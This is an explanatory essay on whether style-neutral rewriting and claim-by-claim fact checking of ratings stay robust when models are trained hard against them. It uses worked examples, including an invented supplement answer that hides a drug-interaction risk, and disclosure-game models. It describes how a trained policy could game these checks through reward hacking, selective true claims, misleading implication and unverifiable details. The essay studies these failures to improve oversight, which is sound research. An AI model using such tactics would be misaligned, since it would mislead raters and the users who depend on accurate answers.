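# Do Style-Neutral and Claim-by-Claim Ratings Hold Up When Models Are Trained Hard Against Them?

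## How neutralized ratings work and what it would mean for them to hold up

Neutralized ratings are judgments of an AI model's answers that set aside how the answers look and sound. Two protocols produce them. Style-normalized rewriting puts every answer into the same plain style before raters compare them. Claim decomposition splits an answer into short claims that a person or a program can check separately. Developers care about both because they use ratings to train models, and a model rewarded for pleasing raters may get better at that without getting more accurate. It is an open question whether neutralized ratings still protect against this when a model is trained hard against them. The model might instead learn to persuade through content, for instance by choosing true facts that mislead or adding plausible details that no rater can check.

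### From ratings to a trained model

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes two answers to the same prompt and a rater picks the better one. From many thousands of such choices developers fit a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number. In the standard version, which goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the gap between two scores predicts the rater's choice:

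P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%.

From then on, the score is used in place of the rater's judgment, and researchers call it the proxy reward. They call the model being trained the policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy.

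Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three easily confused quantities. The oracle reward is what developers want, such as correctness as careful experts would judge it with no time limit. The human reward is the rating ordinary people give when they have only a few minutes. The proxy reward imitates the human reward, including its weaknesses. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while the oracle reward stays flat or falls.

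How much of this happens depends on optimization pressure, meaning how far training or selection pushes the policy toward high proxy reward. A common gauge is KL divergence, which measures how far the trained policy's answers have moved from the starting model's. It is zero when each answer is as likely from one as from the other, and it grows as the trained policy gives more answers that the starting model would rarely have produced. For best-of-n, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to 1.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at n = 16 and 5.9 at n = 1,000.

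*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller proxies on its labels. As optimization pressure rose, the gold score first climbed and later fell. The study also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL divergence can be used to compare stages of one method but is poorly suited to comparing different methods. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), which has a similar set-up, links the safe amount of pressure to the amount of rating data. It finds that the gain grows roughly as the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Collecting ten times as many comparisons therefore raises the useful KL budget by only about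 2.3 nats.

Neither study used human raters, so their results cover only a proxy's errors in matching its standard, not errors in the standard itself. Neutralized ratings are meant to correct errors in the standard, which more data of the same kind would not fix.

### Why raters approve some wrong answers

Checking a fact takes longer than noticing that a text reads well. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to score answers for overall quality and another to mark specific errors. Factual errors lowered the quality scores much less than refusals to answer did. They then told the models to write either assertively or cautiously, and compared the crowdworkers' error marks with their own careful annotations. Crowdworkers overlooked factual errors in general, and more of them when the answer was assertive. The models are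 long out of date, but the result is about readers, who have presumably changed less.

Layout also affects ratings. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a widely used training set and found that when only one of two answers had list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. On pairs built to differ in one feature (length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness), the feature correlated on average at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and at −0.12 with people's. So a policy can get a higher reward by using a presentation feature that human raters mildly dislike.

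Some of what raters reward is hard to classify as either manner or content. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave people versions of one model that differed only in their instructions. The version told to put accuracy above agreement scored 81.9% on a benchmark in which a simulated user keeps pushing for wrong answers, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions. People who talked with the more accurate version rated it less respectful and less satisfying. The study does not show how much of that was due to tone. A neutral rewrite that softened the tone would still have to keep the disagreement, because removing it would change what the answer says.

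### Style-normalized rewriting, step by step

The policy writes two answers. Another language model rewrites each under a fixed instruction to use one plain style and keep the content. A person or a program compares each rewrite with its original and discards any that changed the facts. Raters choose between the remaining rewrites without seeing the originals, and developers train the reward model on those choices.

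Developers must still decide whether to give the reward model the original answers or the rewrites. The original answers include presentation, so the reward model can learn to reward any feature that happens to accompany the preferred content. If it is given the rewrites instead, every answer the policy writes during training must be rewritten before it is scored. That is slower and more expensive, but it removes the most obvious way for style to influence the scores again.

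One has to look outside chatbot rating to find a working instruction of this kind. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) studied models that decide consumer complaints. A rewriter put each complaint into a plain, neutral, polite and chronological style while keeping every fact, claim and request at its original strength and certainty. For one deciding model, this shrank the gaps between writing styles typical of different education and income levels by 94% and 87%, and the model remained about as sensitive to real differences in the facts. For another model, two of the gaps changed direction.

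Rewriters also make mistakes. Two outside models that audited Priest's rewrites flagged material changes of fact in 3.3% and 11.7% of them. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), an automatic check marked 9 of 400 paraphrased chatbot answers as potentially invalid. A few percent of random errors would mostly add noise to the ratings, but predictable errors would be worse because a policy trained hard against the ratings might learn wordings that the rewriter makes stronger.

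Expressed confidence is hard to neutralize. The rewriting prompts in *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026), meant to hide whether a person or an AI wrote a peer review, remove both emphatic adjectives and hedges such as "may". This turns "the treatment may help" into "the treatment helps", so the rater judges a stronger claim than the policy made. Keeping the hedges, as Priest did, avoids this problem but lets a policy keep winning approval by sounding sure.

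### Claim decomposition, step by step

Claim decomposition starts from a single answer. An extractor, usually a language model, lists the separate claims in it. For each claim a search turns up evidence, and a verifier, which may be a person or a model, decides whether the evidence supports the claim. An aggregation rule then turns the verdicts into one number. The simplest rule is factual precision,

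P = S / T,

where T is the number of claims extracted and S the number that the evidence supports.

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for claim-by-claim ratings. The team asked models for biographies, had annotators break each one into facts, and had other annotators check the facts against Wikipedia. ChatGPT at the time scored 58.3%. A biography held between 26 and 41 facts on average and cost about four dollars to check by hand, so the team also built an automatic version. Their formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that the source does not contradict itself, and that every claim matters equally. The last assumption causes the most trouble when rating misleading answers.

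SAFE, a later system, extends the method beyond biographies. It rewrites vague claims so that they make sense alone, checks whether each is relevant, and looks for evidence through Google Search. *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only claims that evidence could in principle settle, leaving out advice, opinion and fiction. It was still in use in 2026, for example in *Only Say What You Know*. VeriScore combines precision with a recall term, which is the number of supported claims divided by the median number of claims that models make on that sort of prompt, capped at 1. The recall term penalizes answers that say too little, but it doesn't measure whether they include the claims the reader needed, so an answer can replace the decisive fact with another true one without lowering its score. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*,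 fault all three systems for crediting supported claims that are irrelevant to the prompt.

### One answer through both protocols

Take an invented case. Someone with chronic insomnia, who also takes a blood thinner, asks whether to try a supplement called Noctavel. The policy answers:

> Great question, and good news! **Noctavel is a clear winner.** In a 2021 trial, 62% of users slept better within two weeks. It contains magnesium, which nerves need to function. Pharmacies in more than thirty countries sell it without a prescription. Night nurses at a hospital in Lyon recommend it.

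Suppose the trial figures are genuine and 60% of the people who took a dummy pill in the same trial also slept better. Suppose also that Noctavel dangerously strengthens blood thinners and that no record of the nurses exists.

A neutral rewrite drops the greeting and the bold type and changes "a clear winner" to something like "a suitable choice". The rest stays almost word for word because the rewriter is meant to keep the content. Claim decomposition produces five claims: the trial result, the magnesium in the product, the role of magnesium in nerves, the pharmacies and the nurses. The evidence supports four of them, so P = 4/5 = 0.8.

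| Part of the answer | After neutral rewriting | After claim checking |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting, bold type, "clear winner" | Gone or toned down | Outside the score |
| 62% without the dummy-pill figure | Still there | Supported, full credit |
| Magnesium placed right after the trial result | Still there if the order stays | Two supported claims; the hint that one explains the other is not on the list |
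| Nurses in Lyon | Still there | Unsupported, lowers P |
| Missing warning about blood thinners | Still missing | Not on the list |

A policy in training can raise its score without becoming more honest. If it drops the claim about nurses, P rises to 4/4. If it keeps that claim and adds five trivial true ones about magnesium, P rises to 9/10. An honest answer might give the 62%, the 60%, the magnesium content and the warning about the interaction with blood thinners. It also scores 4/4 if the search finds that interaction, but only 3/4 if it does not, which is below the original misleading answer's 0.8. What training rewards therefore depends partly on how the scoring rule treats claims that the verifier cannot settle.

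### What content-level persuasion is

Content-level persuasion means winning approval for a wrong or misleading answer through the answer's substance, regardless of its wording. The Noctavel answer contains the three main forms of this persuasion.

Selection means stating true claims and leaving out the ones that would change the reader's mind, as when an answer includes the 62% but not the 60%. Misleading order or implication leads the reader to a false conclusion that the answer never states, here that magnesium explains the better sleep. Because the conclusion is unstated, an extractor cannot extract it. A rater who sees the claims one at a time may not pick up the suggestion, but the person who later reads the whole answer does. Unverifiable specifics are precise, plausible details that the rater cannot check with the means available, like the nurses in Lyon.

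Selection and implication are both ways of paltering, or misleading someone with statements that are each true. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the example of an adviser who mentions a fund's strong past returns and omits its high risks. Their definition requires an intention to mislead, but the question about ratings does not. If training rewards answers that leave people with false beliefs, the policy will produce more of them, whether or not anything inside the model should be called an intention.

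Min and colleagues, who designed claim checking, saw part of the problem. They give an example of a short biography of Mary I of England that is almost entirely accurate but never explains how she regained her place in the succession and became queen. They also caution that their score may not suit human writing that contains intentional or implicit deception. A policy trained hard enough against the score could come to write in much the same way.

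Unverifiable details raise a separate difficulty, because a rater who cannot check an answer must rely mostly on the argument given for it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people exam problems too hard for them, together with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Adding an explanation that argued for the answer raised acceptance of correct answers from 61% to 75%. Acceptance of wrong answers also rose, from about 53% to about 58%, based on the study's reported precision and recall. The smaller increase is uncertain, with only 25 people in each condition, and the explanations evidently carried some useful information too. However, a style-neutral rewrite would have kept the explanations, because they are content rather than style.

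### Three possible outcomes, and the missing experiment

Testing whether a protocol holds up requires a measure from outside the protocol. A natural choice is how often raters approve misleading answers, with independent experts deciding which answers mislead. Wen and colleagues used a similar measure for wrong answers. They computed it only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, to avoid mistaking a change in difficulty for a change in persuasiveness. It would also help to count how many misleading answers the policy produces, since a protocol might make them rarer but the remaining ones more convincing.

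Suppose raters approve 40% of the starting model's misleading answers, and 70% after heavy training on ordinary ratings. If the same amount of training on neutralized ratings leaves the figure near 40%, and misleading answers have not become more common, the protocol holds up. If the figure rises to 55%, the protocol helps, but the model still becomes more persuasive through content, and it matters whether the figure would level off or reach 70% with more training. If the figure ends at 80%, raters are worse off than with ordinary ratings.

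That last outcome is plausible. Flattery and overclaiming sometimes make a careful rater suspicious, and a rewriter removes these warning signs. A list of verified claims may make an answer seem more trustworthy than it is. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) also argues formally that removing one feature from the reward can shift the pressure onto others.

No published experiment appears to decide between these outcomes. Such an experiment would have to train a policy on human ratings of rewritten answers, at several levels of optimization pressure, and then measure how often the content misleads people. *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (2025) is the nearest case, and it studies chatbots that play fictional characters. A model restyled human-written replies to resemble machine-written ones before they went into a reward model's training data, and the rate of human disagreement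 fell from 14.2% to 2.8%. Restyling can evidently change which replies annotators pick, but this result comes from fixed texts, before any policy had been trained against the restyling.

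## Theory: where optimization pressure goes when a feature is removed from the reward

Without that experiment, we can still work out which outcomes are possible and what determines which one occurs. Theorists first studied what happens when someone optimizes hard for an imperfect score that never changes. Neutralized ratings raise the further question of where optimization pressure goes after developers notice one imperfection and remove it.

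### Optimizing a fixed, imperfect score

Gao and colleagues fitted simple curves to the rise and fall of the gold score in their experiments. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling the curve is

R(d) = d(a − b·d),

and for reinforcement learning it is R(d) = d(a − b·log d). The constants a and b depend on the reward model, and b shrinks as the reward model grows. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and is back at zero by d = a/b, so a developer who spends four times the KL divergence of the peak has lost the whole gain. The team settled on this formula with data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

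Gao and colleagues explain the constants a and b by different versions of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Part of any high score is luck, so selecting for high scores raises true quality less than it raises the scores. This lowers a, but under simple assumptions it can't make the gold score fall. The fall, which b describes, comes mostly from answers unlike any the reward model was trained on. For example, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better, which stops being true at some length. The study didn't cover policies that actively manipulate the score, because the models of 2022 were too weak to do that, and Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for stronger models.

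Removing one feature from the reward does not necessarily prevent over-optimization. *Direct alignment* methods train a policy straight from comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits these methods. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but it did not reduce over-optimization and may have made it worse. Smaller models and models with smaller KL budgets relied more on simple features such as length. If that holds generally, removing style would matter least for capable models under heavy training, which are the ones at issue here.

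*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proved that such a decline can be unavoidable. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world, but a machine's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so increasing one attribute eventually reduces another. The model also assumes that going far enough in any direction leads to states that are either impossible or bad, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall very low. Under these conditions, pursuing the fixed objective eventually leaves the person arbitrarily badly off, whichever attributes it includes. This happens because, whatever minimum standard the person sets, the machine can raise its score above that of the best-scoring state that meets the standard by slightly reducing an omitted attribute to increase an included one. The machine therefore ends up below the standard.

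Something similar could happen with claim checking. An answer has limited room, and factual precision doesn't measure whether it includes a warning, so the warning missing from the Noctavel answer is an unmentioned attribute in this sense. The theorem doesn't apply literally, because the harm one answer can do is limited.

The remedy in both lines of work is to keep changing the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can get steady improvement by regularly switching the objective to the attributes that currently matter most, provided the machine wastes nothing and moves slowly between updates. Gao and colleagues calculate, under simplifying assumptions, that splitting a reinforcement learning run into k rounds, each with a reward model trained on fresh ratings, adds b·d·log k to the final gold score.

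### The objective and its optimum

Neutralizing ratings is a single update of this kind, and Lamparth and colleagues ask what one such update does. They start from the usual RLHF objective:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here x is a prompt, y an answer, r the proxy reward, π the policy in training and π₀ the starting model. The KL penalty β is the price, in reward, of each nat of divergence. The best policy under this objective has a known form:

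π\*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

Training multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. At β = 1, if one answer scores a point higher than another, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.7. Training can therefore also increase features that don't affect the reward. If the starting model's high-scoring answers tend to be more flattering, the trained model will flatter more.

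To remove a feature from the reward, Lamparth and colleagues use linear regression on a fixed set of answers, the audit set, to estimate how strongly the reward depends on each feature in a list. They then subtract the estimated contribution of the targeted feature. On the audit set, this makes the reward's dependence on that feature exactly zero and leaves its dependence on the others unchanged, so a check of the targeted feature on the same set will always pass.

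This models style-normalized rewriting reasonably well when the reward model is given only the rewrites. It fits claim decomposition less well because that protocol replaces the whole score.

### A worked example with a fixed KL budget

The effect is easiest to see with numbers, which are invented here. Suppose every answer has a quality q, a presentation s and a content persuasion c, each measured in standard deviations of the starting model's answers. In that model the three follow independent normal distributions with mean zero. The proxy reward is

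r = 0.5q + 0.6s + 0.4c.

With a linear reward and normal distributions, training shifts each feature's average without changing its spread. When the features are independent, each shift equals the feature's weight divided by β, and the KL divergence is half the sum of the squared shifts.

If the developer uses a KL budget of 2 nats, about as much as best-of-19 sampling, the squared shifts must add up to 4. This matches the square-root law of Aouad and colleagues, under which K nats can raise the average reward by at most √(2K) standard deviations, or 2 here. The budget therefore fixes the total distance the policy can move, and the reward weights determine only the direction.

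Under the full reward, q rises by 1.14, s by 1.37 and c by 0.91. If the weight on s is zero, as it would be with a perfect neutral rewrite, the same optimization budget leaves presentation unchanged and raises q by 1.56 and c by 1.25. The policy becomes both better and more manipulative than under the full reward, with both increases 37% larger, because the budget that had gone to presentation now goes to the other two features.

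Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm persuasion does. Let the true value of an answer be

V = q − 0.5s − kc,

where k is the harm per unit of content persuasion. Compared with ordinary training, neutralizing adds 0.42 through better quality and 0.68 through less presentation, and it costs 0.34k through more persuasion. It therefore helps until k passes about 3.3, where a unit of persuasion does more than three times as much harm as a unit of quality does good.

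The threshold of 3.3 only compares the two kinds of training with each other. Compared with the starting model, ordinary training improves answers only if k is below 0.5, and neutralized training only if k is below 1.25. If k is between 1.25 and 3.3, both make answers worse, but neutralized training does less harm.

### The same example with a fixed KL penalty

Developers often fix the penalty β instead of the budget. With β = 1 and independent features, c rises by 0.4 whether or not the reward includes presentation. Removing presentation therefore shifts no optimization pressure to persuasion, and the policy ends up closer to the starting model.

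The result changes if presentation and persuasion are correlated across the starting model's answers. Rewarding presentation then also shifts persuasion, by 0.6 times the correlation.

| Correlation of s and c | Shift in c, full reward | Shift in c, presentation removed | Change in V |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 − 0.3k |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| +0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 + 0.3k |

A negative correlation might arise if the starting model's glossy answers tend to be short on argument. Rewarding gloss then holds persuasion down, and removing that reward lets persuasion rise fourfold. In this case, neutralizing does harm as soon as k passes 1. With a positive correlation, the model's glossy answers also tend to be slyly argued, so removing the reward for gloss reduces both.

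It is unclear whether a fixed budget or a fixed penalty better describes real training. Many developers set β but also rescale the rewards during training to keep their spread constant, and Lamparth and colleagues point out that this changes the effective penalty. In the example, removing presentation shrinks the reward's standard deviation from 0.88 to 0.64. Rescaling restores it by multiplying the remaining weights by 1.37, which gives the same result as a fixed budget. At a fixed budget, persuasion rises after the removal unless its correlation with presentation is above roughly 0.34.

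Substitution is therefore possible but not inevitable. Even a flawless rewriter can't rule it out, because it depends on how the developer holds optimization pressure fixed and on which features are correlated in the starting model. The sign of the relevant correlation has to be measured and may differ between models. Some features are negatively correlated. For instance, Lamparth and colleagues found that answers siding with a person whom others had judged to be at fault were shorter than the rest.

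### Five possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify the effects of removing a feature by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the edited reward, using the same β for both. They look at the change in average true reward and in the average of each of the other *spurious* features. A feature is spurious if the true reward does not depend on it when the other features are held fixed.

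| Outcome | Average true reward | Other spurious features |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Rises | No change |
| Contaminated success | Rises | At least one shifts |
| Bias substitution | Falls or stays the same | At least one shifts |
| Overcorrection | Falls | No change |
| No effect | Stays the same | No change |

Overcorrection has two causes. The developer may have subtracted too much of the feature's contribution, in which case subtracting only part of it would help. Or the feature may have carried useful information, as length does when longer answers are more complete, in which case no partial removal helps. Lamparth and colleagues suggest trying a range of partial removals to find out which cause applies.

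Any shift in persuasion counts toward these labels, including a fall, so one has to look at the direction of the shift as well as the label. In the example with a correlation of +0.5, neutralizing reduces persuasion and raises true value, yet the outcome is labeled a "contaminated" success. With a correlation of −0.5, the outcome is a contaminated success when k is below 1 and bias substitution when k is 1 or more.

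A more serious difficulty is that content persuasion that harms people is not spurious under the strict definition, because the true reward depends on it. A developer who followed the definition would leave it off the list of spurious features. A shift of optimization pressure onto persuasion would then look like overcorrection if true reward fell, and like success if it rose. The sensible course is to list persuasion anyway, much as Lamparth and colleagues do with expressed confidence in their training experiment.

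### Why a fixed test set cannot tell them apart

An easy way to try to predict the outcome of editing a reward is to score the old and new rewards on an audit set, for example by how often each prefers the better of two answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score of this kind can in general distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the developer knows the true reward of every answer in the set.

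The proof is by construction. Let the true reward be quality, and let the proxy reward be an equally weighted sum of length, confidence and quality. The three features are independent in the audit set, and the developer removes length from the proxy reward. The four starting models differ only in how length correlates with confidence and quality in their answers. The results below use β = 1, and the third model's correlation of 0.1 could be any small positive number.

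| Length with confidence | Length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four cases have the same audit set, true reward and two versions of the proxy, so every score computed from them is also the same. The cases differ in their starting model, which the audit set does not describe. A larger audit set, or one with more labelled features, would not help.

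Confidence falls in the row for bias substitution, although the name suggests that optimization pressure has moved onto confidence. The proof still works if the correlation between length and confidence is changed to −0.5. Confidence then rises by 0.5, and the true reward still falls by 0.1.

The theorem rules out only a guarantee, so audit scores may still be useful. Xueru Wen and colleagues, whose results Lamparth and colleagues cite, trained ten reward models with different amounts of error in their data. The models' accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well policies did under best-of-n sampling, and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. Such a benchmark is informative, but reward models with similar accuracy still led to quite different policies.

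The proof also requires the audit answers to come from a different distribution than the starting model's. If the developer samples the audit set from the starting model and knows β, they can use the formula for the optimum to predict the trained model's averages by weighting each answer by exp(r/β). This works for light training, but under heavy training the policy concentrates on answers that the starting model almost never gives, and a sample of ordinary size will contain few or none of them.

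Scores based only on rankings also don't measure the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward doesn't change the rankings, but it changes the trained policy as much as halving β would. In the worked example with independent features, doubling alone would raise the shift in persuasion from 0.4 to 0.8.

A study might correctly find that people judge rewritten versions of the answers it tested more accurately than the originals, but that would not show what a policy trained on such judgments will write.

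### What measuring the trained policy adds

The companion theorem is more encouraging. It shows that a developer can identify the outcome by training a policy on each version of the reward, then measuring the true reward and every listed spurious feature in both policies. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by exactly these quantities. It doesn't depend on how the second policy was trained, so the theorem covers policies trained on claim-by-claim scores as well as those trained on rewritten answers.

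Researchers who edit a reward should therefore run best-of-n sampling or a short round of reinforcement learning with it, ideally from at least two starting models of different origins, and report what happened to the features they weren't trying to change. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for removing reward biases and found too little reported about any of them to establish that it succeeded.

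Two requirements are hard to meet for the protocols discussed here. The developer needs the true reward, and would have to use expert judgments on a sample of answers in its place. The developer also needs a complete list of features. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). But a policy could keep all three steady while learning to omit inconvenient facts or invent details that nobody can look up. They acknowledge that even a thorough test can show only that no substitution occurred among the features measured.

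Averages can also hide misleading behaviour. If a policy misleads only on the few prompts where raters cannot check the answer, the average of any persuasion measure might barely change.

### What the linear picture leaves out

In the worked example, true value changes in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Training therefore either helps at every KL budget or harms at every budget, and the threshold of 3.3 is the same at 2 nats as at 20. The curves in Gao et al. bend downward instead. A linear model leaves out the extreme answers that a reward model misjudges, so it probably overstates how well both kinds of training work under heavy optimization.

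Lamparth and colleagues work through one nonlinear case, in which the reward also contains the square of the feature to be removed. All the outcomes in the table still occur, but the choice of audit set alone can now change the outcome. In one of their settings, an audit set whose answers are average on the targeted feature leads to a correction that lowers true reward by 0.10. If the audit answers average 1.5 standard deviations below that, the estimated dependence changes sign, so the correction rewards the feature instead of penalizing it, and true reward rises by 0.14. The same could happen to a developer who estimates a style correction on one model's answers and applies it to another's.

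The example also assumes that raters give content the same weight after the presentation is gone. Without polish to go by, they may rely more on a well-chosen set of facts or a precise-sounding detail, which rewriting leaves in place. Suppose rewriting raises the weight on persuasion from 0.4 to 0.6. At a KL budget of 2, persuasion then rises by 1.54 instead of 1.25, quality rises by 1.28 instead of 1.56, and neutralizing beats ordinary training only until k reaches about 1.3. The case for neutralizing is thus quite sensitive to how raters respond to rewritten text.

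Unlike in the example, there is probably a limit to how much presentation can raise ratings. Once an answer has enough headings and compliments, adding more stops helping. With enough training on ordinary ratings, a policy would exhaust these gains and turn to content-level persuasion anyway. If so, neutralizing presentation would only make that persuasion appear sooner, and the protocol would look worse in comparisons after a short training run than after a long one.

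Finally, if we represent persuasion as a single number with a constant weight in the reward, we assume that the rater is passive. Real raters may notice that an answer is one-sided and mark it down, or wonder why an obvious figure is missing.

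## Theory: when true but selected claims mislead a rater

Economists expect a sensible buyer to wonder why a figure is missing, just as a rater might. In their models of disclosure, a speaker has evidence that a listener can check, and the speaker cannot fake it but can choose how much to show. A flawless claim checker would put a policy in the same position, because false claims would no longer earn reward and the policy could only select among true ones. These models therefore help show how much protection even perfect claim checking could give.

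### Why hiding bad news can stop paying

Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure About Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both from 1981, gave reason for optimism with an argument economists call unraveling.

Suppose a seller knows the quality of a product, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The seller can prove the quality at no cost or say nothing, and buyers pay whatever quality they expect. If every seller said nothing, buyers would expect 50, so any seller with a quality above 50 would gain by proving it. Only sellers below 50 would then stay silent, and their average quality is 25. Sellers between 25 and 50 would now gain by proving their quality, which would lower the average among the silent to 12.5, and so on until only the worst seller had nothing to gain.

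If buyers assume the worst when sellers say nothing, sellers will disclose what they know without a law requiring it. Similarly, a rater who assumed the worst whenever an answer about a supplement left out drug interactions would give the Noctavel answer a low rating, so the policy would gain nothing by omitting the warning.

### When silence still pays

The argument depends on the listener knowing that the speaker has the evidence. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) credits a 1985 paper by Ronald Dye with starting a line of models in which speakers hide bad news even though everyone reasons correctly. In the simplest version, some speakers have nothing to show, and the listener cannot tell them from speakers who are hiding something.

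Suppose half the sellers do not know their product's quality. Silence is then only weak evidence of a bad product. Informed sellers hide any quality below about 41, which is also the average quality that buyers correctly expect from a silent seller. If nine in ten sellers know their quality, the cutoff falls to 24. Language models often lack relevant facts, so a missing warning may not be deliberate. As models become better informed, raters will have more reason to be suspicious of omissions.

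Unraveling also fails if listeners are too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a laboratory game in which a sender could reveal or withhold private information before a receiver acted. Senders revealed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and on average those expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. People who rate AI answers probably get little such feedback, since they seldom find out what an answer left out.

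### Ten tests with room for three

Even a skeptical listener faces a further problem when the speaker has no room to show everything. An answer of a few sentences must leave out most of the evidence, so an omission is not suspicious in itself. Milgrom's paper also describes an equilibrium (a situation in which neither side gains by changing its behavior) for this case, in which the speaker shows the most favorable findings.

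Suppose someone asks whether a product works, and laboratories have run ten tests of it. Each test comes out favorable with probability 0.8 if the product works and 0.4 if it doesn't. The rater starts with a 50% belief that it works. The policy has room for three results and shows three favorable ones.

A rater who takes the three results at face value reasons that each is twice as likely if the product is good. Together they multiply the odds by 2³ = 8, so the probability that the product is good rises to 8/9, or 89%. That would be correct if someone had picked the three tests at random.

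But the policy chose them, so they show only that at least three of the ten tests were favorable. With a good product this happens 99.99% of the time, and with a bad one 83.3% of the time. The correct probability is therefore

P(good | three shown) = 0.9999 / (0.9999 + 0.8327) ≈ 0.55.

Factual precision is 3/3 in both cases, because the answer is the same word for word. The cases differ in how the policy chose the results. The answer doesn't include that information, and a neutral rewrite wouldn't add it.

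By choosing which true results to show, the policy can get approval for bad products 13 times as often as it would by picking results at random. Three tests picked at random would all be favorable for only 6.4% of bad products. If the policy picks the best three, it can show three favorable results for 83% of bad products, and a rater who takes the results at face value will be 89% confident in each of those products.

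The table shows how the correct probability changes with the number of tests run and shown, if every result shown is favorable.

| Tests run | Results shown | Rater at face value | Rater who knows how the policy chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 89% | 89% |
| 5 | 3 | 89% | 75% |
| 10 | 3 | 89% | 55% |
| 20 | 3 | 89% | 50% |
| 10 | 5 | 97% | 73% |
| 10 | 7 | 99% | 94% |

A count is more useful than a few examples. A good product will most likely have eight favorable tests out of ten, and a bad one four. If the policy truthfully reports eight, the probability that the product is good is 97%, and if it reports four, the probability is 2%.

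Selection can even help a rater who expects it. If the policy has room for three favorable results but can find only two, a rater who knows there were ten tests can be almost certain that the product is bad. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) shows that for some kinds of measurement error, including the bell curve, selection makes evidence more informative to a rater who anticipates it. Roughly, the best of several noisy results varies less than a single random one, so it is a better guide once the rater corrects for the upward bias from selection.

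### How people respond to selected evidence

Farina and colleagues tested whether people make this allowance. Their 414 student participants played a game with an urn that was equally likely to be red or yellow. Balls marked A were common in the red urn (45%) and rare in the yellow one (10%). The reverse was true of balls marked D, and B and C lay in between. The sender saw the urn's color and some balls drawn from it, and could show the receiver at most one or at most three of them. The receiver then stated the probability that the urn was red. Receivers earned more for accuracy, while senders earned more the higher the stated probability, whatever the urn's color.

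The table gives results from the second half of each session. Excess optimism is the average guess minus the best possible guess given how senders actually behaved. The last column gives the correlation between receivers' guesses and the urn's true color.

| Balls drawn | Most the sender could show | Share of that limit shown | Excess optimism, in points | Correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
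| 1 | 1 | 66% | 6.6 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 1 | 100% | 11.7 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 1 | 100% | 10.0 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 3 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 3 | 95% | 5.3 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 3 | 97% | 12.1 | 0.15 |

When senders had no choice of balls, they often hid bad ones, and receivers who saw nothing guessed 10 to 15 points too high. When senders had more balls to choose from, they almost stopped hiding them and showed their best ones instead. Receivers' errors were about as large for selected balls as for missing ones, but selection was far more common, so it misled receivers more overall.

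Receivers understood part of the problem. When a sender showed a single A, the average guess was 82% if it was the only ball drawn, which is exactly right, and 64% if it was one of 50. The 64% guess would be much too high if every sender showed their best ball, since 50 draws from either urn almost always include an A. But some senders didn't, so the A carried a little information.

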